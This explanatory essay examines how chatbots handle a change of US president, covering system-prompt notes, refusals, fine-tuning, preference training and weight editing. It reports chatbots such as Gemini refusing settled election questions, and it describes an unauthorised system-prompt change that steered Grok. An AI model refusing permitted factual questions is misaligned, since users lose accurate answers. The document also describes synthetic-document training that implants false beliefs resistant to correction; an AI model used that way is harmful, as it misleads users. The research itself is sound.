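Anthropic tells Claude not to mention the election unless it is relevant. What happened with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, shows why a developer might want such an instruction. In May 2025, Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, which had directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Anthropic's note about the election is true and much milder, but a model could also bring it up in unrelated conversations.

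An added line can also affect answers that never mention it. Phan and Nguyen cite work by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues in which changing only the date in the system prompt moved models' scores by up to 14 points on test questions whose answers do not depend on time. GPT-5.2's trouble ignoring a plausible passage suggests that telling a model to disregard a line will not always work either. Developers who add a note about the president should therefore rerun their usual tests as well as the president question.

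### When the line itself goes out of date

After 20 January 2029, a model that still has Anthropic's note will have a false statement in front of the question, a situation Jeripity Venkata created on purpose. His results suggest that a good model will nearly always repeat the false statement, even if its training data contain the right name. Models that follow their context better will repeat an expired note more reliably.

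A date in the system prompt becomes outdated in the same way. When Phan and Nguyen told models in the system prompt that it was 1 January 2025, every model gave only the old province for at least 80% of wards. Without a date, Claude Opus 5.5 had done so for 6%. Software that runs open models can supply an outdated date by accident. Llama 3.1's template has a field for today's date, and if the software leaves it empty, the template fills in 26 July 2024.

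A developer could put an end date in the note, such as by saying that Trump's term runs until 20 January 2029. The model would then have to compare that date with the current one, and the Vietnamese results give little reason to rely on this. Ordinary software could more safely write a new line for each conversation, using a list of officeholders that somebody maintains. That person would have to update the list the same day an officeholder died or resigned. The travel agency that copied Anthropic's note into its own product would have to do all this separately, and would get no notice if Anthropic changed the original.

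### Refusing instead of correcting

A developer that doesn't trust its chatbot on a subject can have it decline to answer. Before the 2024 elections, Google restricted which election questions its chatbot Gemini would answer and sent users to its search engine instead. Microsoft's Copilot redirected many such questions to Bing. In June 2024, Wired found that neither chatbot would answer when asked who won the 2020 American presidential election, more than three years after Biden took office.

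Google kept its limit in place after the election, and in March 2025 the news site TechCrunch found that Gemini still declined many political questions. In one test, Gemini called Trump the "former president" and then refused a follow-up question meant to clarify this. Google attributed the error to Trump's non-consecutive terms and said it was working on a correction. Refusing political questions had not prevented the outdated answer, and in this case a refusal stopped the user from clearing it up.

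Fortune (2024) reported that five secretaries of state, the officials who run elections in their states, had complained that Grok gave false ballot deadlines. They asked for Grok to send users with election questions to a voting information site. X, the platform that offered Grok, then made it begin its answers to such questions with a referral to Vote.gov, the government's site, but Grok still answered the questions below the referral.

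A refusal suppresses right answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot names the wrong president in 5 of every 100 replies. A successful correction would make all 100 replies right, while a refusal would remove the 95 right answers along with the 5 wrong ones. Refusing may be sensible for a few hours after a shooting, when reports conflict and nobody can verify an answer. It is much harder to justify for a fact as settled as the result of an election four years earlier. Refusals also prevent the developer's own tests from detecting the fault, so it can reappear when the refusal rule misses a question.

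### The America.gov chatbot

Outsiders can struggle to tell whether an operator has corrected a chatbot or silenced it, as the launch of America.gov on 29 September 2026 showed. The White House's National Design Studio built the site, and the General Services Administration (GSA) runs it. Stan (2026) reports in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* that its chatbot runs on Gemini and Grok and answers from about 29,000 government websites.

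The report that the chatbot called Trump a former president is based on a screenshot from MeidasTouch, a liberal media company. Raw Story quotes the chatbot's reply to a user who asked whether a president had ever been criminally indicted: "Official records show former President Donald J. Trump has been criminally indicted". But the chatbot had the newer fact available, since Weissert reports that, when asked about a run in 2028, it answered that Trump "has already been elected twice (2016 and 2024)".

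The old title may have come from the official records. Prosecutors indicted Trump in 2023, when he was out of office, so documents from that year refer to him as the former president. If the chatbot took the phrase from one of them, a search of government websites had put the outdated words in its context. A note naming the current president might not have helped, because the user had not asked who the president was.

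Most of the answers that embarrassed the administration were correct, including those on the 2020 election, term limits and climate change. The chatbot also called the Pentagon the headquarters of the Department of Defense, a name Trump had ordered his administration to replace with "Department of War". That answer was outdated only if one goes by Trump's order.

While Trump was still speaking at the launch, the site began to decline "political questions", including whether he had been impeached or convicted of felonies. In *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6*, Lotz (2026) describes asking the chatbot at about 9:15 the next morning who won the 2020 election and getting a refusal, while it told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won. By the time the article appeared that afternoon, Lotz was getting answers like those from shortly after the launch. *US government's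 new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that on 30 September the chatbot declined to discuss fraud in the 2020 election but still rejected Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever.

The White House did not explain the refusals. It promised in a statement to Lotz that the site "will continue to be updated" to give Americans accurate and reliable federal information. An official had been slightly more direct with CNN fact-checker Daniel Dale, telling him that Trump and the administration "have been clear about issues surrounding the 2020 election", according to Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026).

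Critics suspected political interference. According to Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026), Dale reported that the administration appeared to have changed the chatbot to stop it from correcting the president's false claims. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, told Lotz that chance might explain the mixed answers, but that the guardrails could also be aligning the answers with what the president or his party wants. Lotz worried that the answers carry the government's authority while the public cannot see the instructions behind them.

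David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the government's personnel office, gave Lotz some harmless explanations. A factual question about an election may be close to what the model treats as too political, so whether it answers may vary by chance. Gemini and Grok may also differ on which questions are too political, and America.gov can reuse a stored answer for up to two hours. These would explain why two people got different replies on the same morning, but they explain less well why, during the launch event, the chatbot began refusing questions it had just answered. That change looks more like the result of a new instruction.

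By 1 October, neither the White House nor the GSA had disclosed any technical change. The wording of the refusals varied between reports, which suggests that a model was writing them under an instruction, since a simple filter would normally return the same text each time. Such an instruction would make the chatbot refuse questions based on their subject, whether or not it had been answering them correctly. It would probably cover a question about indicted presidents, so the words "former President Donald J. Trump" would be hidden rather than corrected.

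## Correcting the answer by further training

The travel agency, whose system prompt starts empty, gets the old name unless it adds its own note. Further training changes the weights, so everyone who uses the new version gets the correction. But the new weights must still produce the old president's name when someone asks about the past.

### The old answer has to survive

"Joe Biden was president in 2023" will always be true. If training replaced Biden's name with Donald Trump's wherever the model links it to the presidency, the model would name the current president correctly but get history wrong. *History Matters* (Yin, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) therefore distinguishes between correcting an error, where the old answer should disappear, and updating a fact, where the model should keep the old answer and link it to the right period.

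Their benchmark, AToKE, contains 8,820 chains of facts from YAGO, a public database. One chain lists successive American presidents with their years in office. Each chain ends with an invented future fact, so that even a model trained on very recent data has something new to learn. After the update, the model answers four kinds of question, illustrated below with the handover of January 2025.

| Measure | Fact | Period stated? | Example | Right answer |
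|---|---|---|---|---|
| CES | Current | Yes | Who is president from 2025 to 2029? | Trump |
| CRS | Current | No | Who is the current president? | Trump |
| HES | Historical | Yes | Who was president from 2021 to 2025? | Biden |
| HRS | Historical | No | Who was president in the previous term? | Biden |

Trump served both before and after Biden, so a model could score well on questions about the American presidency by always answering "Trump". A test therefore has to include questions about Biden's term.

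### Training on questions and answers

The plainest method is to fine-tune the model on pairs such as "Who is the president of the United States?" and "Donald Trump". The loss is −ln p, as in pretraining, with p now the probability of the answer. Each step moves the weights a small distance in the direction that reduces the loss fastest:

θ′ = θ + η ∇ ln p(answer | question).

Here θ stands for the weights, ∇ is the slope with respect to each weight, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

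In a simplified case, training adjusts the scores of two names directly. Each step adds η(1 − p) to the new name's score and subtracts the same amount from the old name's, where p is the new name's current probability and η is the learning rate. If the new name starts at 25%, as in the earlier example with 1,200 sentences, and η is 1, its probability rises to 60% after one step, 77% after two and 84% after three. The gains get smaller because 1 − p shrinks as the new name becomes more likely.

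A real step changes weights that the model also uses for other questions. To a first approximation, a step on question q changes the log-probability of the same answer to another question q′ by

η ∇ ln p(answer | q′) · ∇ ln p(answer | q).

This product is large if the two questions depend on the same weights in the same way. A training step on one sentence may mostly strengthen the link between those exact words and the name, which does little for other wordings. With many paraphrases, the effects of particular wordings tend to cancel out, while the link between the office and the name grows with each step. The product can also be large for questions whose answers shouldn't change. "Who was president in 2023?" resembles the training question, so training on the new fact alone may make "Trump" more likely there too.

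Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue formally in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* that a training sentence determines only how the model should complete that sentence. Many different sets of weights fit the sentence equally well but give different answers to other prompts, and the loss has no term that favours the set a developer would want.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 3,000 facts, with one question for each. The model gave the new answer to 99% of the questions it was trained on, but to only 76% of reworded ones.

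Fine-tuning has less to change when the model has already learned the new president's name but gives it a low probability. Training then mainly raises that probability, as in the temporal alignment experiments on Llama 2. If the model never saw the name, training also has to store it in the weights.

### Training on documents

A developer can also continue pretraining on documents that mention the new president, using the same next-token loss as before. News articles about an American president are plentiful within days of the inauguration. There may be few articles about the holder of a lesser-known office, so the developer can have a language model write more.

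Slocum, Minder and colleagues tested this method, called *synthetic document finetuning*, in *Believe It or Not* (2025). They began with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact is true. A language model generated types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then generated ideas for individual documents, wrote them and revised them. The researchers mixed 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web texts and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture. They put the same marker before every synthetic document and excluded the marker from the loss. Without the marker and the web texts, the model tended to bring up the new fact in answers to unrelated questions.

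For the president, one document might report the signing of a bill and another might be a school quiz. Most would mention Trump's office only in passing, as real text does. The researchers also trained on paraphrases of the original description and found that diverse documents were a main reason the model could use a fact in new situations.

The researchers used mostly false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F, because they wanted to know how firmly a model can adopt a claim. They compared training on documents with a persuasive system prompt and with AlphaEdit, a recent weight-editing method. Both the prompt and the documents led the model to use the claim in related tasks, while editing mostly failed to. The researchers then told the model that its training had included something false, or had another model argue against the claim. The prompted model often abandoned the claim, but the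 model trained on documents usually kept it unless it contradicted basic knowledge.

A new officeholder should be one of the easier cases, because if a model's training data end before the handover, they contain nothing that contradicts the change. But even after learning the new fact, the trained model still refused 20% of the time when asked about events after its cutoff, on the grounds that they were too recent, compared with 50% before training. A developer would also need to train on the direct question and change any cutoff date in the system prompt that made a refusal seem right.

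A model that keeps answering "Trump" when users push back could be just as hard to correct in February 2029, when a user rightly tells it that somebody else is president.

### Preference training

After training on documents, a model may have stored the new name and still not give it reliably. Preference training is aimed at this problem. The usual method, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), uses pairs of replies to the same question, one preferred (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻). Training compares the current model π with a fixed copy π₀ from before this stage:

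Δ = ln [π(y⁺ | q) / π(y⁻ | q)] − ln [π₀(y⁺ | q) / π₀(y⁻ | q)]

L = −ln σ(βΔ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The margin Δ measures how far training has moved the odds towards the preferred reply. The constant β, often 0.1, controls how far the model may move from the copy.

Suppose the copy gives "Donald Trump" a probability of 25% and "Joe Biden" 75%. Training starts with Δ = 0 and a loss of 0.693. When the two probabilities have swapped, Δ is 2.2, but the loss has only fallen to 0.589. DPO therefore keeps raising the probability of the right reply relative to the wrong one long after the right reply has become more likely, which is one reason developers have to limit how long they train.

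The rejected replies in DPO usually come from the model itself. This works well when those replies are wrong, but after a model has trained on the new facts, many of its replies are correct. If the preferred reply is "Donald Trump" and the rejected one is "The president is Donald Trump, who began his second term in 2025", DPO would make the second reply less likely even though it is true.

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, found this in 85.2% of their pairs. Their solution starts with a judge model, GPT-5 mini, which checks whether the rejected reply has the facts right. If it is wrong, training proceeds as usual. If it is right, they reverse the preference and give the pair a weight of

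w = p / (1 − p),

where p is the share of pairs with a real factual error. With p = 0.148, w is about 0.174. Of every 1,000 pairs, 148 push the model towards the style of the preferred replies with a weight of 1, and 852 push it away with a weight of 0.174. Both sides add up to 148, so the effects of style cancel and the factual difference remains. Simply discarding the 852 pairs would leave the style effect of the other 148. The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, and only if the difference in style is the same in every pair.

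The method was tested on Llama 3.1 8B with 8,819 changes of fact from AToKE. The model was first trained on paraphrased sentences and questions about the old and new facts, and then on preference pairs.

| Training | CES (new fact, period stated) | CRS (new fact, no period) | HES (old fact, period stated) | HRS (old fact, no period) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.038 | 0.011 | 0.179 | 0.115 | 0.086 |
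| Sentences and questions | 0.905 | 0.880 | 0.782 | 0.974 | 0.885 |
| The same, then ordinary DPO | 0.608 | 0.633 | 0.823 | 0.887 | 0.738 |
| The same, then style-debiased DPO | 0.985 | 0.989 | 0.954 | 0.998 | 0.982 |

Ordinary DPO undid much of what the model had just learned about the new facts. The style-debiased version improved all four scores, and recall of the old fact for the period when it was true rose from 0.782 to 0.954. The same experiment on two other models supports the explanation. With Qwen3 8B, only 13% of rejected replies were wrong, and ordinary DPO lowered the overall score by 36 percentage points. With Gemma 4 E2B, 73% were wrong, and the score fell by only 1 percentage point.

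The score of 0.982 comes from a test that used the same four kinds of question as the training data, mostly reworded. The test included no questions about consequences, such as who the new vice-president is, so the score does not show that a model would handle every question about a new president equally well. The AToKE results also come from one run per setting, and GPT-5 mini both labelled the training pairs and graded the answers.

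In another experiment by Yamamoto and Kawahara, on questions about long stories, style-debiased DPO gained about 3 percentage points from 10.9 million tokens of preference data. They estimated that getting the same gain by training on more documents would have taken about 409 million tokens. The gain varied between runs, so the ratio is rough, but it suggests that once a model has stored the president's name, training on more documents is an inefficient way to make it give that name.

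### Training the note into the weights

A developer with a working system prompt can use it to produce the training data. In *context distillation*, the model first answers many questions with the note in its context. Training then teaches a copy to give the same answers without the note, by minimising

L(θ) = average over q of KL( p₀(· | note, q) ‖ p_θ(· | q) ).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. The original model p₀ stays fixed, and only the copy's weights θ change.

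For "Who is the president?", the original model with the note answers "Trump", so the copy learns to answer "Trump" without the note. For a question about baking, the note should make no difference, so training keeps the copy's answer the same. The answers are already in the model's own style, which avoids the problem that Yamamoto and Kawahara had to correct. But the copy also learns any mistakes the original makes despite the note. If the original still calls Trump a former president when asked about criminal indictments, the copy will learn to do the same. Someone therefore has to check the answers before training on them.

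Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, studied a closely related method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. The method trains a *cartridge*, a small stored set of the internal vectors a model computes while reading, so that the model answers as if a much longer text were in its context. The experiments used patient records and Llama 3.1 8B, but a developer could store a list of officeholders in the same way.

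Keeping a cartridge up to date took a lot of compute. Training it on only the new material took a fifteenth as much compute per update as also repeating all the old training data, but after thirteen updates the cartridge was no better than one that had never been updated. Repeating half of the old data worked about as well as repeating all of it, and took about half as much compute as starting again. If weights behave similarly, a developer who distils a new note after every election should keep the earlier training questions and mix them in with the new ones.

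Shepard also tested short corrections placed beside an outdated stored text. On questions that required combining two facts, the model used an ordinary correction about a third of the time. When the correction named the question it answered, the model used it more than nine times in ten. False corrections that named the question worked almost as well, so the model was responding to the wording, not to whether the update was true. A developer who has to override a distilled note in 2029 should therefore write "The president of the United States is" followed by the new name, not just report an inauguration.

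A developer can instead train a model once to accept whatever facts the developer later puts in its prompt. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3 8B on documents about thousands of invented facts. Each document followed a prompt that stated its fact inside a special tag. They then put new facts in the tag and measured how often the model used them as its own knowledge, without citing the prompt. The rate was 9% before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

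This method is attractive for facts about officeholders because the developer could change the name without another training run. But it worked less well for events after the model's cutoff, where the model more often named the prompt as its source. That counted as failure in the experiment, but in an answer about the president it would be harmless and perhaps preferable. A more serious limitation is that, when challenged, the model gave up facts supplied this way more readily than facts trained in individually.

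### Calculating a change to the weights

Weight editing is the most targeted method. Its best-known forms date from 2022, when researchers hoped to change a single fact without ordinary training. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where a model retrieves a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its hidden states. Then they added random noise to the subject's name, which made the right answer less likely, and restored the original hidden states one at a time. Some of the states that did most to bring the answer back were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward parts of those layers.

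Such a part contains a matrix W that turns an input vector k into an output v = Wk. Meng and colleagues treated this as a lookup, in which the *key* k identifies the subject and the *value* v holds the information the layer adds about that subject. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), writes a new value for one key. An edit to make Trump the president would use "the United States" as the subject and have three steps.

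The software runs the model on about 50 short random texts that each end in "the United States". It records the key at the last token of each text and averages these keys to get k\*.

Without changing the weights yet, it then searches for a value v\* that would make the model complete "The president of the United States is" with "Donald Trump" if the layer produced it at that token. The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "The United States is a", to preserve the model's other associations with the country.

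Finally, the software replaces W with

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

C summarises which directions are common among keys, and the researchers estimated it from Wikipedia text. Multiplying W′ by k\* gives exactly v\*, so the layer now returns the new value for this subject. For any other key k, the output is

W′k = Wk + s(v\* − Wk\*), where s = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

The number s measures how much k resembles the edited key, k\*. It is 1 for k\* and should be close to 0 for an unrelated subject such as France. If s were 0.1 for France, France would receive a tenth of the change.

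ROME edits one fact at a time, and the edits interfere with each other. In *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025), it struggled with 100 edits to GPT-J and practically stopped working beyond that. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, had already developed MEMIT to insert many facts together. It collects the new keys in a matrix K and the differences between the desired and current values in a matrix R, then changes W by

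RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹.

C₀ is C scaled by a factor that sets how strongly the edit preserves the layer's old contents. The formula is a least-squares compromise between old and new facts, so it does not reproduce any new value exactly. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (six in GPT-J). After 10,000 edits with MEMIT, GPT-J gave the new answer to 96.7% of the edited questions and 89.7% of paraphrases. With ROME, the figures were 21.0% and 19.6%.

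These tests did not include questions about the past. Yin and colleagues added such questions in the AToKE benchmark. Models edited with ROME scored almost 100% on the new fact when the question gave its period, but on the old fact they scored 2.4% when the question gave the period and 1.6% when it did not. MEMIT did no better on the old facts. After several edits to the same chain of facts, recall of all the earlier ones fell below 0.3%, so a model edited after every election would recall little besides the latest result.

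This happens partly because a language model reads from left to right. In "The president of the United States in 2023 was", it computes the key at "States", before it reaches the year. The key is therefore the same as for a question about 2026, and the edited layer returns the new value for both. Later layers could still take the year into account, but the search for v\* does nothing to make them do so.

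Yin and colleagues also tried editing both the old and the new fact into the model with their years, and making the model predict those years. With ROME, this raised the score for the old fact from 2.4% to 20.3% when the question stated the period. With MEMIT, that score reached 30.3%, but the score for the new fact fell from 99.7% to 86.4%. The style-debiased method scored far higher, at 95.4%. The two studies used different models and grading methods, so the exact gap means little, but those differences alone probably don't explain such a large one.

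Another problem is that the key identifies the subject but not the question. When Ye and colleagues asked MEMIT-edited models other questions about an edited subject, the models preferred the newly inserted answer to the right one in 70 to 75% of cases. An edited model might therefore name Trump when asked for the capital of the United States. They also found that recent chat models can often reason correctly from an edited fact, so older tests may underestimate what editing can do with a capable model.

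### Editing compared with plain fine-tuning

Researchers long treated fine-tuning as a weak baseline for editing methods to beat. Yang and colleagues traced much of its weakness to how earlier studies had trained the models. Those studies trained on one fact until the model had memorised it, then moved on to the next, and later facts overwrote earlier ones. Ordinary training goes through the whole set of facts several times. Switching only to this order raised one fine-tuning method's success on Llama 3 8B from 75.3% to 99.7%. Updating on small batches instead of single facts also did less damage to the model's general abilities.

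They then trained only a small part of the network, which in Llama was one matrix in a late layer, and compared the result with editing methods on 3,000 facts.

| Method | Edited questions | Reworded questions | General tests (57.3 before) | Seconds per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 26.2% | 23.3% | 25.7 | 9.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5% | 40.6% | 54.7 | 12.3 |
| Fine-tuning one matrix | 99.0% | 75.8% | 57.0 | 0.3 |

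Fine-tuning did worse than two other methods on another dataset, where unrelated text came before the question. It answered 33% of questions correctly, compared with 48% for MEMIT and 40% for AlphaEdit. Both of those methods use random prefixes in training to handle such prompts, and fine-tuning overtook them when the researchers gave it the same kind of data. Fine-tuning also worked with a model of 72 billion weights and 100,000 edited facts, giving the new answer to 99.8% of edited questions and 57.6% of reworded ones.

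*WikiBigEdit* (2025), which presents a benchmark built from changes in Wikidata, likewise describes continual fine-tuning as reliable for large updates, and editing methods as prone to forgetting and distorting facts as edits accumulate. A single change of president is an easier test for editing, since ROME can install one fact almost perfectly. But fine-tuning on a single fact also takes only a fraction of a second, and it makes it much easier to include the facts that should stay the same.

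### A small training set for the president

Yamamoto and Kawahara began with four sentences for each change, giving the old and the new fact with and without a date. They paraphrased each sentence ten times and wrote a question for every version. A dataset about the president could be built the same way, with extra examples for the known weaknesses.

| Purpose | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| New fact | Who is the president of the United States? | Donald Trump, since 20 January 2025 |
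| New fact, dated | Who was president in March 2025? | Donald Trump |
| Old fact, dated | Who was president in 2023? | Joe Biden |
| Old fact, no date | Who was president before Trump's second term? | Joe Biden |
| Earlier term | Who was president in 2018? | Donald Trump, in his first term |
| True claim | Trump won the 2024 election, didn't he? | Yes, he defeated Kamala Harris |
| False claim | Trump won the 2020 election, didn't he? | No, Joe Biden won |
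| Same country, other question | What is the capital of the United States? | Washington, D.C. |
| Same question, other country | Who was president of France in 2023? | Emmanuel Macron |
| After the term | (With 1 March 2029 as today's date) Who is the president? | Trump's term ended on 20 January 2029, and I don't know who succeeded him |

With ten paraphrases of each prompt, the set has 110 examples. It includes the two claims about elections in case Willison is right that models have learned to deny Trump's victories. Training only on the true claim might teach the model to agree that Trump also won in 2020.

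The last row is meant to keep the correction from becoming the next outdated answer. It can work only if the model uses the date in its system prompt, so the developer should include a date in many other examples too. The fine-tuning experiments by van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to repeat such a date much more easily than to apply it everywhere. Nobody appears to have tested whether such examples make a model stop treating a trained-in officeholder as current when the term ends.

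The developer would mix these examples with ordinary conversations and keep some wordings out of training for the test. The test also needs facts that appear nowhere in the training set. If the model was trained on the French answer, getting it right is no evidence that the model can still name the British prime minister.

### Releasing the corrected model

The training run may be the shortest part of the work. Yamamoto and Kawahara trained a model with eight billion weights on all 8,819 changes in fewer than 15,000 steps, using four processors. A commercial model is much larger, but 110 examples is a very small training set.

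A developer can undo a change to the system prompt by deleting a line, but retraining produces a different model, which takes longer to check. The developer has to repeat its tests of general ability and safety, load the new weights onto its servers and keep the old ones in case something goes wrong. Companies that use the model through an API often stay on a fixed version so that their own products don't change unexpectedly, and they keep getting the old answer until they switch. If the developer has published the weights, it cannot correct the copies that people have already downloaded.

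It therefore makes sense for the developer to add a note on inauguration day and include the new president in the next model update already planned. Before removing the note, the developer should ask the updated model the president question with an empty system prompt, as the travel agency's customers will.

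## What a trained-in correction misses and what it disturbs

After a developer corrects a model's answer from Biden to Trump, asking it who is president with an empty system prompt is a necessary but easy test. The model can pass and still name the wrong first lady or say that Trump was president in 2023. The questions below would catch such errors.

| What it tests | Question | Right answer | Likely wrong answer |
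|---|---|---|---|
| Other wording | Who is in the White House these days? | Donald Trump | Joe Biden |
| Another language | ¿Quién es el presidente de Estados Unidos? | Donald Trump | Joe Biden |
| A consequence | Who is the first lady? | Melania Trump | Jill Biden |
| A separate change on the same day | Who is the vice-president? | JD Vance | Kamala Harris or Mike Pence |
| The event behind the change | Who won the 2024 election? | Donald Trump | Joe Biden, or a denial that Trump won |
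| The past | Who was president in 2023? | Joe Biden | Donald Trump |
| Another fact about the country | What currency does the United States use? | The dollar | Donald Trump |
| Challenge | Are you sure? I read that it's Joe Biden. | Still Donald Trump | An apology, then Joe Biden |

The developer should put the same questions to the old version first, since some of the answers may have been wrong before the update.

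Some rows already have an answer. Yang and colleagues' fine-tuned model gave the new answer to only about three quarters of reworded questions. After weight editing with ROME or MEMIT, a model nearly always loses the correct answer for 2023. Yamamoto and Kawahara's training on both facts with their dates kept about 95% of such answers.

The Spanish question is harder to judge, because the usual benchmarks for edited facts are in English. ROME ties the new fact to the key the model computes at the last token of "the United States". "Estados Unidos" has different tokens, so the edit changes the Spanish answer only if the model computes similar keys for both names. Fine-tuning could in principle miss the Spanish question too, since training on the English question changes the Spanish answer only to the extent that both depend on the same weights. The correction may well carry over in a large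 multilingual model. A developer could translate some of the training paraphrases into several languages and hold out one language for testing.

### What follows from a new president

A model that has learned that Trump is president and that Melania Trump is his wife can infer that she is the first lady. It has to learn who the vice-president is separately. A model whose data end in 2023 has seen years of text in which Trump's vice-president is Mike Pence, so if it reasons correctly from the one corrected fact, it may well answer "Mike Pence". Better reasoning makes this mistake more likely. The training data therefore needs separate examples about Vance, the cabinet and the 2024 election.

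*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark called RippleEdits to test for such consequences. For a new president, its tests would include questions that combine the edit with facts about the new holder ("Where was the president born?"), identify the country through another fact ("Who is president of the country that Hawaii belongs to?") or call the country by another name ("the USA"). Other questions check that unrelated facts about the same subject stay unchanged. The researchers counted only edits that had succeeded and only questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand.

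When a question used another name for the subject, the edited models answered correctly at least 87% of the time in every setting. They did badly on most other tests. GPT-2 edited with ROME got 27% of the logical consequences right, 38% of the two-step questions and 38% of the facts that should have stayed the same. When the researchers read 200 wrong answers from a Llama model edited with ROME, they found the old answer in 20.5%, something like "unknown" in 45%, and a wrong name or unrelated text in the rest.

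Models had the most trouble with the logical consequences of an edit when its subject was famous. With ROME on GPT-J, a six-billion-weight model, accuracy on these consequences was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. The second figure is discouraging for edits about the United States, although the edits in both groups were false, such as moving a capital to another country. The benchmark also has 2,000 true, recent facts, but these mostly concern obscure subjects, whose Wikipedia pages had about 190 views a day, compared with about 7,400 for the popular group. A change of president is a true fact about a famous subject, so none of these groups matches it closely.

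*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu et al., 2023) came closer to the president question. One of its two datasets consists of real changes between April 2021 and April 2023, mostly in who held an office, such as Rishi Sunak becoming British prime minister. A typical question asks who is married to the prime minister. The researchers edited GPT-J, which had no training data about these changes, and kept only chains of facts in which it could recall every original link. They wrote three versions of each question and counted the model as right if it answered any of them correctly.

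| Method | New fact recalled | Multi-step question, answered directly | Multi-step question, with steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing (old answers) | – | 34.3% | 46.8% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 19.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| MEND | 99.0% | 16.0% | 38.2% |
| ROME | 100% | 0.3% | 11.3% |
| MEMIT | 100% | 0.3% | 4.8% |

(MEND trains a second network that turns an ordinary training step into a narrower edit.) With ROME and MEMIT, the model recalled every new fact but could use almost none of them. The way ROME works suggests two reasons. If the question contains "the United States", the edited layer returns a value computed to make the model output "Donald Trump", so the model may give that name even when the user asks for the president's wife. If the question contains "the American president" instead, the key that triggers this value may not occur.

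Writing out the steps helps because it puts the new name in the context. Once the model has written "The president is Donald Trump", it needs only its old knowledge of whom Trump married. Current models often reason this way before they answer, and Ye and colleagues found that recent chat models can often reason from an edited fact. The figures for GPT-J therefore probably overstate the problem today, though they still apply to a chatbot that answers immediately.

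If an edited model gets the first lady wrong, it may have failed to use the new president's name, or the edit may have damaged what it knew about Trump's marriage. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) describes a test that separates these cases with questions about the edited fact, the unedited fact and the two combined. The paper also distinguishes questions in which the edited fact is the first step ("Who is the first lady?") from those in which it is the second ("Who is the president of the country that Hawaii belongs to?").

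In both older studies, giving the model the new fact as text worked better than editing its weights. A later comparison, *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026), tested every method on the same subjects and found the same ranking, but even the best method, retrieving the new fact as text, scored only 0.40 on GPT-J and 0.44 on Qwen 2.5 7B. Cohen and colleagues reported higher scores, partly because they left out failed edits and questions the model could not answer before the edit.

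Training on documents avoids much of this difficulty, because the documents can state the consequences and leave the model less to infer. An article about a state dinner can mention Melania Trump as first lady, and one about a tied Senate vote can mention Vance as vice president. To test inference, the developer then needs consequences that the documents don't state, such as the name of the secretary of state.

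### Facts that should have stayed the same

An edit can update the right facts and still damage others. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in GPT-J on RippleEdits. For each edit, it calculated the share of dependent facts that the model updated correctly, and the share of facts meant to stay the same that the model got right before the edit and wrong afterwards.

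| Method | Dependent facts updated | Facts to be preserved that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| MEMIT | 58.2% | 65.9% |
| PMET | 58.9% | 66.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| GLAME | 68.2% | 54.5% |
| Average | 62.5% | 64.7% |

If five facts should change with the president and twenty should stay the same, an edit at the average rates would make about three correct updates and introduce about thirteen errors. AlphaEdit did the most damage, although it is designed to protect existing knowledge. GLAME, which uses a graph of related facts, did best on both measures.

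Edits damaged preserved facts more when the model stored many of them close together. Facts about the United States are probably crowded in this way, since training text links the country to so many people, places and events. The researchers found this correlation across edits but did not vary the crowding themselves. Their method plans the dependent and preserved facts together and abandons an edit if the plan looks unlikely to work. It improved both kinds of score by at least 7%.

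A developer also has to decide which facts to check. Facts about the same country are obvious candidates, but *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) notes that an edit can also change seemingly unrelated facts if the model represents them similarly. An established way to find these facts is to compare gradients between pairs of facts, much like the product that determines how a training step on one question affects another. The paper's method, CLaRE, compares hidden states instead, which takes only part of one forward pass per fact. A developer could use it to rank thousands of facts by their closeness to the presidency and test the nearest ones after the update.

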